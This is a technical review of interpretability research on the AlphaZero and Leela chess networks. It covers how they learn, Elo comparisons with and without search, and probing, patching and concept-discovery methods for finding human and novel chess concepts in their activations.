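# Learned look-ahead and new concepts in superhuman chess networks

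## What are these chess networks, and how do researchers look inside them?

AlphaZero is a chess program that DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source project that rebuilt the same method and has since improved on it. Both programs combine a neural network, which takes in a chess position and outputs numbers, with a search program, which uses those numbers to explore lines of play. Earlier chess programs judged positions by rules that human experts had written and tuned. In AlphaZero and Leela, chess knowledge is stored in millions of network parameters set by training, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what the networks have learned.

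Researchers have searched these networks for concepts that human players already use, concepts missing from human chess theory, and representations of future moves. This work depends on how the networks learn, how they are built and how well they play, and on a few tools for reading and altering what happens inside them.

### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write AlphaZero's network as a function with two outputs:

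$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The policy output $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each legal move. A move here means one turn by one player, which programmers call a ply. The value output $v$ estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). Leela's value output instead gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

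The search program runs outside the network and calls on it again and again, so it is an external search. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree, choosing a move at every position it passes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for Leela, which follows AlphaZero's closely. The search takes the move with the highest value of

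$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the average evaluation of everything the search has seen beyond that move, $P$ is the probability from the policy output, $n$ counts the earlier visits to that move, $N$ counts the earlier visits to all the moves in the position together, and $c$ sets how much weight unexplored moves get. Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times and $c$ is 1.5. One move has an average of 0.20, a policy probability of 50% and 80 visits; it scores about 0.29. Another has an average of only 0.10 and a policy probability of 10%, but just 4 visits; it scores 0.40, and the next simulation goes there. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search then passes that evaluation back up the path, flipping its sign at every step because a good position for one player is a bad one for the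 other.

During AlphaZero's training the search ran 800 simulations before each move. The share of visits that each move received forms a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is normally a better guide than the raw policy output because it takes account of what happened further down the tree. AlphaZero drew the moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ended with a result $z$. Training then adjusted the parameters to reduce this quantity:

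$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a value output that misjudged the result. The second penalises a policy output that differs from the share of visits the search gave each move, and the third keeps the parameters small (its $c$ is a separate constant from the one in the search rule). If the policy output gives a knight sacrifice 20% and the search spends 70% of its visits on it, training raises the 20%. The next games start from a better first guess, so the same 800 simulations look further ahead, and the loop repeats. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in about nine hours, using several thousand of Google's specialised chips.

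The policy output is therefore trained to match the result of looking ahead through hundreds of positions, but the network has to produce it in a single pass, without trying out any moves. It could do this by storing a very large number of patterns that tend to go with good moves, or it could have learned to do some looking ahead of its own. Training rewards either, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it has learned.

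### Two ways to build the network

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, a design that came from image recognition. It receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one marking the player's pawns, another the opponent's knights and so on, for the current position and the seven before it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe what follows as 20 blocks in a row, each of which adds its result to what it received:

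$$z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)$$

The numbers $z_d$ are the network's activations at depth $d$, which represent what it has computed so far about the position. Inside a block, a convolution combines each square with the squares near it. Silver and colleagues pointed out that this suits Go, where stones act on their neighbours, better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Information about a rook on a1, for example, needs several layers to reach a8.

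Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, argue for transformers, the design behind large language models, because they let any part of the input exchange information with any other part within one layer. Leela's developers had already switched to transformers by then. Most of the look-ahead research examines a network called T82-768x15x24h, where the numbers after the hyphen mean 768 activations for each square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads in each layer. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, count 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the same network, but the difference doesn't affect any of the results.

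Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, as a language model does with pieces of text that are roughly word fragments, so every square has its own 768 activations at every layer. Attention heads copy information between squares. For each receiving square, a head computes 64 weights, one per sending square, and mixes the sending squares' information in those proportions. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and the 360 heads together have about 1.5 million. Monroe and Chalmers plotted these weights for a later and larger Leela-style network and found that most heads link squares that are one move apart for some piece, such as a bishop or a knight, and that one head always points to the opponent's queen.

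To score a move, Leela takes the final activations of the square the piece leaves (the source square) and the square it lands on (the target square). It turns each into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. The score for a knight going from g1 to f3 therefore depends directly on the final activations of only those two squares. Leela then removes illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Because the output ties each move to its source and target squares, it is a reasonable guess that earlier layers also store information about a move on those squares, which gives researchers a place to look for it.

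Two features of Leela complicate the experiments. It adds to its attention weights a term computed from the whole board, so researchers can easily see where a head sends information but have trouble seeing why. The original network also receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues wanted to alter positions automatically and could not easily invent a matching history for each, so they retrained the network slightly to work from the current position alone. The retrained version played as well as the original. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original, with the real history of each game.

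T82's developers trained it on search results from an earlier Leela network instead of putting it through the self-play loop itself. This gives it much the same target as self-play would. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained the newest Leela network the same way, on a fixed set of games from an April 2024 run. Generating games takes by far the most computation of any part of the AlphaZero method. Monroe and colleagues found that the strength of the searching player that produced the games mattered much more than the design of that player's network.

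### What is superhuman, and what is not

"Superhuman" describes the full engines, which combine a network with external search. AlphaZero showed this strength in a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, a version of the leading conventional engine. Such engines had by then long surpassed the best human players. With one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Leela with its newest kind of network has also beaten current versions of Stockfish, in one knockout cup and two larger events of the Top Chess Engine Championship listed by Monroe and colleagues.

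Removing the search takes away much of this strength. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, computed Elo ratings from a tournament between engines and networks playing without search. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. They anchored the scale by setting their own 270-million-parameter transformer, trained to imitate Stockfish, at 2299. Monroe and colleagues later anchored their ratings to the same network.

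| Network | Policy output only | Value output, one move deep | With 400 search simulations | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Newest Leela network (191 million parameters) | 2374 | 2466 | not measured on this scale | Monroe and colleagues |

In the first column, the program plays the move that the policy output ranks highest. In the second, it makes each legal move in turn, uses the network to evaluate the resulting position, and picks the best move, which is already a search one move deep. T82 with 400 simulations is rated 566 points above its policy output alone, so the engine with search should score about 96% against the network without it. T82 and the transformer are probably the same network. Ruoss and colleagues describe their T82 as convolutional, but its dimensions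 are those of the transformer, and when Sandmann and colleagues entered the transformer in a tournament with T82's rating fixed at 2292, the transformer was rated 2268.

Other figures for Leela's strength look inconsistent at first, because a larger network was rated several hundred points lower than a slightly smaller one on the chess site Lichess. Jenner and colleagues cite LazyBot, a Lichess account that plays using only the policy output of a Leela network slightly smaller than T82. By May 2024 it had reached ratings above 2600 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and in rapid, which allows somewhat longer. Sandmann and colleagues put T82 itself on Lichess. The latest version of their paper gives its ratings on 28 October 2026 as 2306 in bullet (the fastest form), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid.

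The difference probably comes from the playing conditions. Sandmann and colleagues' account played only other programs. It drew its first five moves at random in proportion to the policy output to vary its games, so it will sometimes have opened with a move that the network ranked low. Jenner and colleagues do not give a breakdown of LazyBot's opponents or say how it chose its openings. The opponents alone can matter a lot. Ruoss and colleagues' own transformer reached 2895 on Lichess against people but 2299 against programs, and they offer three possible reasons. First, people resign hopeless positions, whereas programs play on, and the transformer sometimes failed to finish off a won game. Second, the two groups of players seldom meet, so their ratings may have drifted apart. Third, programs may punish an occasional tactical mistake more severely. Ruoss and colleagues also measured Leela's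 policy output in blitz against programs only, with almost no randomness in the opening. It scored 2224, which is much closer to Sandmann and colleagues' 2099 than to 2600.

None of these figures shows that the T82 network is superhuman. Jenner and colleagues judge it clearly weaker than the best human players and far stronger than most amateurs. The newest network rates 82 points above T82 when both use only their policy output, but even with the one-move search it rates almost 400 points below T82 with 400 simulations. The newest network is probably of grandmaster strength in fast games, because it rates above the transformer that reached 2895 against people, a grandmaster's level in blitz, but Monroe and colleagues rated it only against other programs.

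### Reading and altering a network's activations

After each layer, Leela holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations for the position in front of it, and none of them comes with a label. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one particular fact from them. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One of their examples is the bishop pair: the function gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 if not. To look for it, they run AlphaZero's network on many thousands of positions, record the activations $z_d$ at one depth, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

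$$g(z_d) = \sigma(w^\top z_d + b)$$

comes as close as possible to the right answer, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network itself stays as it was. The test is how well the probe does on positions it has not seen before.

A high score means that a simple weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, but the trained network may not have computed it. The network's input already records where every bishop stands, so a probe could find the bishop pair there before the network had computed anything. McGrath and colleagues therefore run the same probe on the raw input and on a network with random parameters, and credit the trained network only with the improvement over both. They note that such methods still show correlation, not causation. The activations can contain information that no later layer uses.

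To find out what the network uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the output, and for that they need a measure of how far the output moved. Take a position with a white king on g1 and a white rook on e1, against a black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The rook goes to e8 and it is checkmate. Suppose the policy output gives this move a probability $p$. Its log odds are

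$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log odds are 0. Now let an intervention lower the log odds by 1.88, the average fall that Jenner and colleagues measured in one of their experiments on chess puzzles. The new log odds are −1.88, and turning them back into a probability gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx \frac{1}{1+6.55} \approx 0.13$$

The move's probability has fallen from 50% to 13%. The same fall in log odds takes a move from 90% to 58%, or from 99% to 94%. These changes differ widely in percentage points, but each divides the odds by 6.55. If an intervention lowers the network's score for one move and leaves the other scores alone, that move's log odds fall by the same amount whatever its initial probability. Researchers can therefore average the effect over positions where the move starts with different probabilities.

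Activation patching uses two versions of a position. In the rook example, the altered version could lack the pawn on h7, so that the rook's check on e8 is no longer mate because the king can escape to h7. The experimenter runs the network on the altered position and stores its activations, then runs it on the original position. At one chosen layer of this second run, the experimenter replaces the activations of one square, such as e8, with the stored ones, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the log odds of the rook move drop sharply, the original activations on e8 at that layer carried information that depends on the h7 pawn and that the output relies on. If the log odds hardly change, the network's information about that pawn is either on other squares at that layer or does not affect the move.

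The choice of alteration affects what a patching experiment can detect. Removing the rook would also ruin the move, but it would change the activations all over the board and reveal very little about how the network recognises the mate. A useful alteration changes the board only slightly but has large consequences. Some effects are also trivial. For example, overwriting the activations at h7 in the first layer will matter in any case, since the two inputs differ only on that square.

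In ablation, the experimenter sets part of the network to zero and compares the outputs before and after, so no second position is needed. In the rook example, that part could be the single attention weight through which one head carries information from h7 to e8. If the log odds of the mating move fall, the output depended on that route. Ablation is cruder than patching because it can put the network into a state that no real position produces, and the output may get worse for that reason alone. Jenner and colleagues guard against this by running the same kind of ablation on other weights or squares, where their hypothesis predicts little effect. If an ablation has no effect, the network may still use that route, since another head may carry the same information.

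Patching and ablation show that the network's output depends on certain activations, but not what those activations mean. Researchers can use a probe to find information in the activations, but this doesn't show that the output depends on that information. Even combining the methods doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe found. For example, a probe might read the coming checkmate from the activations on e8, and patching those activations might stop the network from choosing the rook move, even though the later layers were responding to other information stored on the same square.

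## Did AlphaZero learn the concepts that humans use?

McGrath and colleagues released their AlphaZero study in November 2021 and published a revised version in the journal PNAS the following year. Later searches for concepts inside chess networks build on it. Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks, such as a neuron in an image classifier that responds to mountain tops, but those networks had learned from data that people made and often labeled with human categories. AlphaZero trained without human games, so any human concepts in its network would have to come from chess itself, not from imitating people.

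### Where the concepts came from

McGrath and colleagues defined their concepts as functions that a computer could run on hundreds of thousands of positions. They took 93 of these functions from Stockfish 8, the engine that AlphaZero beat. Its programmers had written an evaluation formula that adds up separate terms, such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. The king safety term, for example, depends on how well pawns shelter the king and on the number and kind of pieces attacking the squares around it. They used version 8 rather than a newer one because an earlier book on AlphaZero's games had used that version for its comparisons.

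They wrote another 116 functions themselves. Some are yes-or-no tests, such as whether the player to move is in check or whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. Others count things, such as isolated pawns.

These labels only approximate what a chess player means by the words. McGrath and colleagues point out that no grandmaster's judgement matches Stockfish's formula exactly, and that other engines, or other versions of Stockfish, would give different numbers.

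### How the probes worked

The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For each numerical concept, the researchers used 100,000 positions to fit the probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions, so that guessing would be right half the time. They used the same human games throughout. If they had used AlphaZero's own games, the positions would have changed as it improved, and a change in a probe's score could have come from the positions instead of the network.

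Each layer of AlphaZero's network produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. With that many numbers to draw on, a probe can easily fit its training positions by coincidence. The researchers therefore used sparse probes, which minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g(z_n)-c_n\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$, $g(z_n)$ is the probe's estimate from the activations, and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the probe's weights. The second term makes every nonzero weight costly, so most weights end up at zero and the probe reads only a small part of the layer.

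For numerical concepts the score is $r^2$, the share of the variation in the concept's value that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during its million training steps. They then plotted the scores for each concept as a surface, which they call a what–when–where plot, with layer and training step as the axes and score as the height. The two baselines, the raw input and the random network, form the surface's edges at layer 0 and step 0. If the surface is low along both edges and high elsewhere, the trained network has computed something related to the concept. The surface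 rises at the training step and layer where this computation appears.

The plots therefore measure how far the network turns information already in its input into a form that a simple probe can read.

### Which concepts the probes found

In many of the plots, scores stay low until about 32,000 training steps and then climb quickly. In the trained network, they rise over the first layers and level off around layer 10. A second training run of AlphaZero gave very similar plots.

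Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, was surprisingly easy to read from AlphaZero's network. From 64,000 training steps onwards, the probe's $r^2$ was above 0.75 after ten layers. McGrath and colleagues plot most of the other probe results without giving exact numbers, and these results vary widely.

| Concept | Source of the labels | How well a probe reads it from the trained network |
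|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8 | $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Player to move can take the opponent's queen | Hand-written | High; rises over the first layers |
| Opponent threatens mate in one move | Hand-written | High; rises through the whole network |
| Threats of all kinds, weighted by importance | Stockfish 8 | Fairly low; peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Imbalance (which types of piece each side has) | Stockfish 8 | Peaks in an early layer; not readable from the last |
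| Own pawns on squares of the same colour as one's only bishop | Hand-written | Low at every layer |
| Total value of one side's pieces | Hand-written | High, but equally high from the raw input |

A low score can have several causes. The probes could detect specific threats well, so the poor result for Stockfish's general threats term may mean that AlphaZero weighs threats differently. The match between Stockfish's term and AlphaZero improved at first, then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. Sparse probes may also miss information that is present in the network. For example, if the network marks a capturable queen with a high activation on the queen's own square, a sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest. Pawn concepts scored worst overall, perhaps because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and information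 about them is spread over more squares.

The concepts that the probes detect less accurately in later layers may be intermediate results that AlphaZero's network uses in a further computation and then discards. Later layers could instead store these concepts in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, and the probes can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the total-score probe was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The players were often halfway through exchanging queens. Stockfish's formula does not need to allow for the coming capture, because its search looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of one, and then the network must evaluate the position alone. This was the first combination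 of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers examined, so they did not pick it for its striking result.

The mate-threat probe supports the same conclusion. It looks for information in the network about whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. In 2021 McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network performs at least a one-move look-ahead, but in the PNAS version they wrote only that it "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because a mate threat depends only on the current board and a network might detect one from a familiar pattern, such as a queen and bishop aimed at a square next to the king. The probe detects whether there is a threat but doesn't identify the mating move, and nobody tested whether the network used this information to choose its moves.

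### Piece values, openings and Kramnik's verdict

To find out how concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value output from concepts alone. They began with the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, written $d_1$ to $d_5$, and fitted

$$\hat{v}=\tanh(w_1d_1+\dots+w_5d_5+b)$$

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of the value output. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of that piece in pawns. After 128,000 training steps these values had moved close to the ones that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

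They then repeated the fit with six Stockfish terms. Material and space had a measurable weight by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights grew substantially only from 32,000 steps onward. Imbalance ended with a weight near zero, which is consistent with the probes' failure to find it in the last layer. The evaluation therefore behaves roughly as if AlphaZero weighed these concepts. But the researchers calculated the concept values from the board, not from the network's activations, so the fit does not show that the network computes its evaluation this way.

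The policy output changed quickly at about the same time. At first it gave White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. After about 25,000 steps it began to favour e4 and d4, the moves that advance the king's and queen's pawns two squares, and e4 became established within 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, Black's four classical replies to e4 rose from 20% to 80% of the probability. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network has to learn what pieces are worth before good opening moves bring it any advantage. Their only evidence is the timing, which depends on training settings such as how often the self-play games switch to the newest network.

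AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, in bits. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 20 moves, to an average of 2.86, equivalent to an even choice among about seven. In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone played e4, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. Part of AlphaZero's remaining variety comes from randomness added in training to encourage exploration.

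Opening choices also differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, Black can answer White's third move by bringing out a knight (the Berlin defence) or by advancing the a-pawn. Two runs gave the knight move probabilities of 93% and 89%, and two others gave the pawn move 89% and 86%. Experts consider the two replies about equally good. The concept plots looked much the same in both runs for which the researchers drew them, but training did not always lead to the same way of playing.

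Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors, compared checkpoints by studying the games they played against each other. He gave his assessments before he saw the other results.

- **16,000 against 32,000 steps:** The later version won all 100 games. Kramnik found that the earlier one had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges.
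- **32,000 against 64,000 steps:** The later version won 79 games and lost one. The main difference was king safety: the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.
- **64,000 against 128,000 steps:** The later version was better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and keep the extra material. The published results are 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games.

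This matches the order in which the Stockfish terms gained weight in the evaluation, with material first and king safety later. Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had each pair of checkpoints play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. The 64,000-step checkpoint was 365 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step one in the tactical openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. The 128,000-step checkpoint was stronger than the 64,000-step one by 152 points in the tactical openings and 123 in the quiet ones. The researchers call these small differences between tactical and quiet openings circumstantial evidence.

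### Looking without a list of concepts

Probes can only find what researchers think to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. At each layer every square has 256 activations, none of them negative. The method searches for 36 fixed patterns, called factors, that can be added together in different amounts to approximate the activations of any square in any position:

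$$\hat{Z}\approx\Omega F$$

Each row of $\hat{Z}$ holds one square's activations, $F$ holds the 36 factors, and $\Omega$ gives the amount of each factor in each square. Shading each square by its amount of one factor shows where on the board that factor is active.

Some of the factors made sense. One shows the player's possible diagonal moves, and another shows the opponent's. In the first layer, these diagonals cover at most three squares, and they get longer in later layers as each convolution carries information farther across the board. This helps explain why probes for threats improve with depth. A factor in the third layer appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help work out exchanges. Another seems to highlight good moves for the player, such as taking an undefended queen.

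The researchers based these interpretations on 50 randomly chosen positions and say that only a quantitative test could confirm them. They could not explain most of the factors in the later layers.

### What a probe leaves open

The controls rule out some simple explanations for the probing results. Many concepts were easier to read from the trained network than from the raw input or a random network, so training made a difference. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere, so the method does not find structure where there is none. Testing the probes on new positions guards against memorisation.

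Other researchers could not check the AlphaZero results directly because DeepMind had not released the network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), Hammersborg and Strümke repeated the method on early Leela networks with the same architecture. They tested eight concepts and a set of random labels at 12 checkpoints and found a "striking similarity" to the published AlphaZero plots. The networks first learned to represent check, and soon afterwards threats to either side's queen. The method does not depend on human games. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), the same two researchers used positions from self-play to probe networks trained on smaller versions of chess.

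A probe can score well even if the network does not represent the concept itself. Positions where a king is unsafe tend to differ from others in many ways, so a probe for king safety can rely on any activation that varies with it. If the same correlation holds in the test positions, the score stays high. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that no particular value of $r^2$ separates a concept that is present from one that is absent.

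A high probe score also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The natural test would be to change the concept and see whether the network's output changes, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a rook is attacking a queen that shields its own king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem but, like ablation, may produce an unrealistic internal state. McGrath and colleagues did not attempt either experiment.

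Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, came closer to testing whether a network uses the concepts it has learned. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex players learn standard patterns such as the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player takes the other and still connects the pieces. The researchers fitted probes for nine patterns and compared them with probes trained on boards with their cells shuffled in a fixed way. A shuffled board contains the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns, so they counted only the difference in accuracy between the two sets of probes.

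Lovering and colleagues also built 100 boards for each pattern to test the program's play. For patterns that help a player connect, the program could win only by using the pattern correctly, and by the end of training it could do so for all of them. Other patterns mark cells that cannot affect the result, so moves there are wasted. The program still made such moves in about a quarter of these tests. Probes were also less accurate on these patterns, so the two methods broadly agree. But they did not check whether the program misplayed the same boards where its activations misrepresented the pattern, so they did not establish that it plays well because of the representations the probes found.

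### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They probed the 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to imitate Stockfish, looking for six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. One theme is the knight outpost, a knight on an advanced square where enemy pawns cannot easily drive it away.

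They used three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers. The first, a sparse concept vector, adapts a method DeepMind developed to extract unnamed concepts from AlphaZero. The second is logistic regression, much like the yes-or-no probes above. Both read the 1,024 activations of the one token from which the network estimates how good a move is. The third is a small neural network that reads all 79 tokens.

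In layers 2 and 5, the concept vectors were about 80–85% accurate for the clearer concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%, where 50% is chance. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations are human-like in the early layers and become alien in the later ones.

The researchers also tested whether the network had grasped the concepts or only memorised typical positions. They used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game, which makes memorised openings useless. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions from strong players' Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. The researchers then took probes trained on standard chess and tested them on these positions.

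| Concept | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
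| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in probe accuracy as 10–20%, but their results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. They take the fall as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the probes may instead be failing to carry over to Chess960. A probe trained on standard positions can learn to detect something that correlates with knight outposts in standard chess but not in Chess960. Its accuracy will then drop even if the network represents outposts equally well in both. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did worse than those trained and tested on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network, but 240 examples are also very few for fitting a probe with 1,024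 weights.

Judged by their play, such networks handle unfamiliar positions better than the probes suggest. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar transformer of the same size and gave it Chess960 starting positions. It chose a legal move 96% of the time, but this is not a hard test, because the pawns stand on their usual squares and can always advance. The quality of its moves is more informative. It picked one of Stockfish's top three moves in 52% of the Chess960 starting positions, compared with 79% of ordinary test positions, and one of the top ten in 89%, compared with 94%. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network adapts its strategy to some extent, though less well than engines that search.

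The fading of concepts in deeper layers does not contradict the AlphaZero study either. The networks differ in design and training, and the concepts are defined differently. Stockfish's terms follow fixed formulas, while the test suite's themes are expert judgements, and a position chosen for a knight outpost may also involve control of the centre. McGrath and colleagues had up to 100,000 training positions per concept, and their probes read the whole layer. Lomasov and colleagues had at most 1,500 standard positions, and their two more accurate probes read one token. As that token gets closer to producing the output, it may lose information about pawn structure that other tokens keep. The probe that reads every token also lost accuracy with depth, but its accuracy was low from the start, at 57–67% on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues report no baseline from the raw input or an untrained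 network, so the high scores at layer 2 may partly reflect how easily a probe can read these themes from the board.

Probes also read AlphaZero's threats, material and imbalance terms less accurately in later layers, while the mate-threat score kept rising. Lovering and colleagues saw a similar split in Hex, where patterns that decide the game at once were easiest to detect in the last layers and long-term patterns in the middle ones. All six of Lomasov and colleagues' concepts are long-term, so one would expect them to become harder to detect as the network selects a move. Low probe scores show only that these probes did not find these concepts, so they cannot establish the further claim that the late layers are "alien". McGrath and colleagues concluded more narrowly from their own plots that their list of human concepts mostly described the early layers, and that understanding the later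 ones would need methods that do not start from such a list.

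## How were concepts unknown to humans extracted from AlphaZero?

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search AlphaZero's network for concepts without a list of human ones. They argue that human and machine knowledge of chess overlap only in part, and they wanted to find the knowledge that exists only in AlphaZero. It could include new ways of combining familiar ideas as well as new ideas.

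"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge", meaning that it must help solve some task and contain nothing superfluous. The paper treats each concept as a direction in the network's activation space, called a concept vector. It concedes that this is a strong assumption and that the method will miss any concept the network stores in another form.

The method starts from positions that AlphaZero learned to handle late in training. In each position, it compares the line of play the search chose with lines it rejected, and computes a vector that separates them. One filter then removes vectors that another network cannot learn from, and a second removes those that seem to fit human games as well as AlphaZero's own. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a longer 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, contains much of the technical detail.

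### Choosing positions and lines of play

Schut and colleagues took two late versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's own games where the two versions' policy outputs ranked different moves highest. They reasoned that such positions involve something AlphaZero learned late, which is therefore likely to be complex. In the preprint, they used 3,974 positions.

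Two networks can also prefer different moves without either being wrong, as McGrath and colleagues' training runs did in the Ruy Lopez. Some of the selected positions may therefore reflect a change in preference rather than new knowledge.

Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's full search from each position. The chosen line is the sequence of moves that the search selects for both sides. A rejected line is another path through the same search tree, with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. The researchers compared whole lines because they were looking for concepts that motivate a plan, and a plan takes several moves.

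AlphaZero might prefer a line because it increases something, such as piece activity, or avoids something, such as losing a piece. The preference might also be arbitrary, so the researchers ignored pairs of lines with similar value estimates and visit counts.

A single rejected line can differ from the chosen one in many irrelevant ways. The method therefore adds more rejected lines, which follow the chosen line for a move or more and then branch off. The last branch comes five moves before the chosen line ends, which leaves enough moves to compare.

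### Finding the vector

Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. The chosen line has $T$ moves, and the last branch comes at step $\tilde T$. The method looks for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_{t,j}^- \quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde T$$

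The product $v^\top z$ gives each position a score by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of $v$ and adding up the results. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$ keeps the vector sparse, as an L1 penalty did for McGrath and colleagues' probes. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. If a concept matters only to the player making the plan, the comparison uses every second position.

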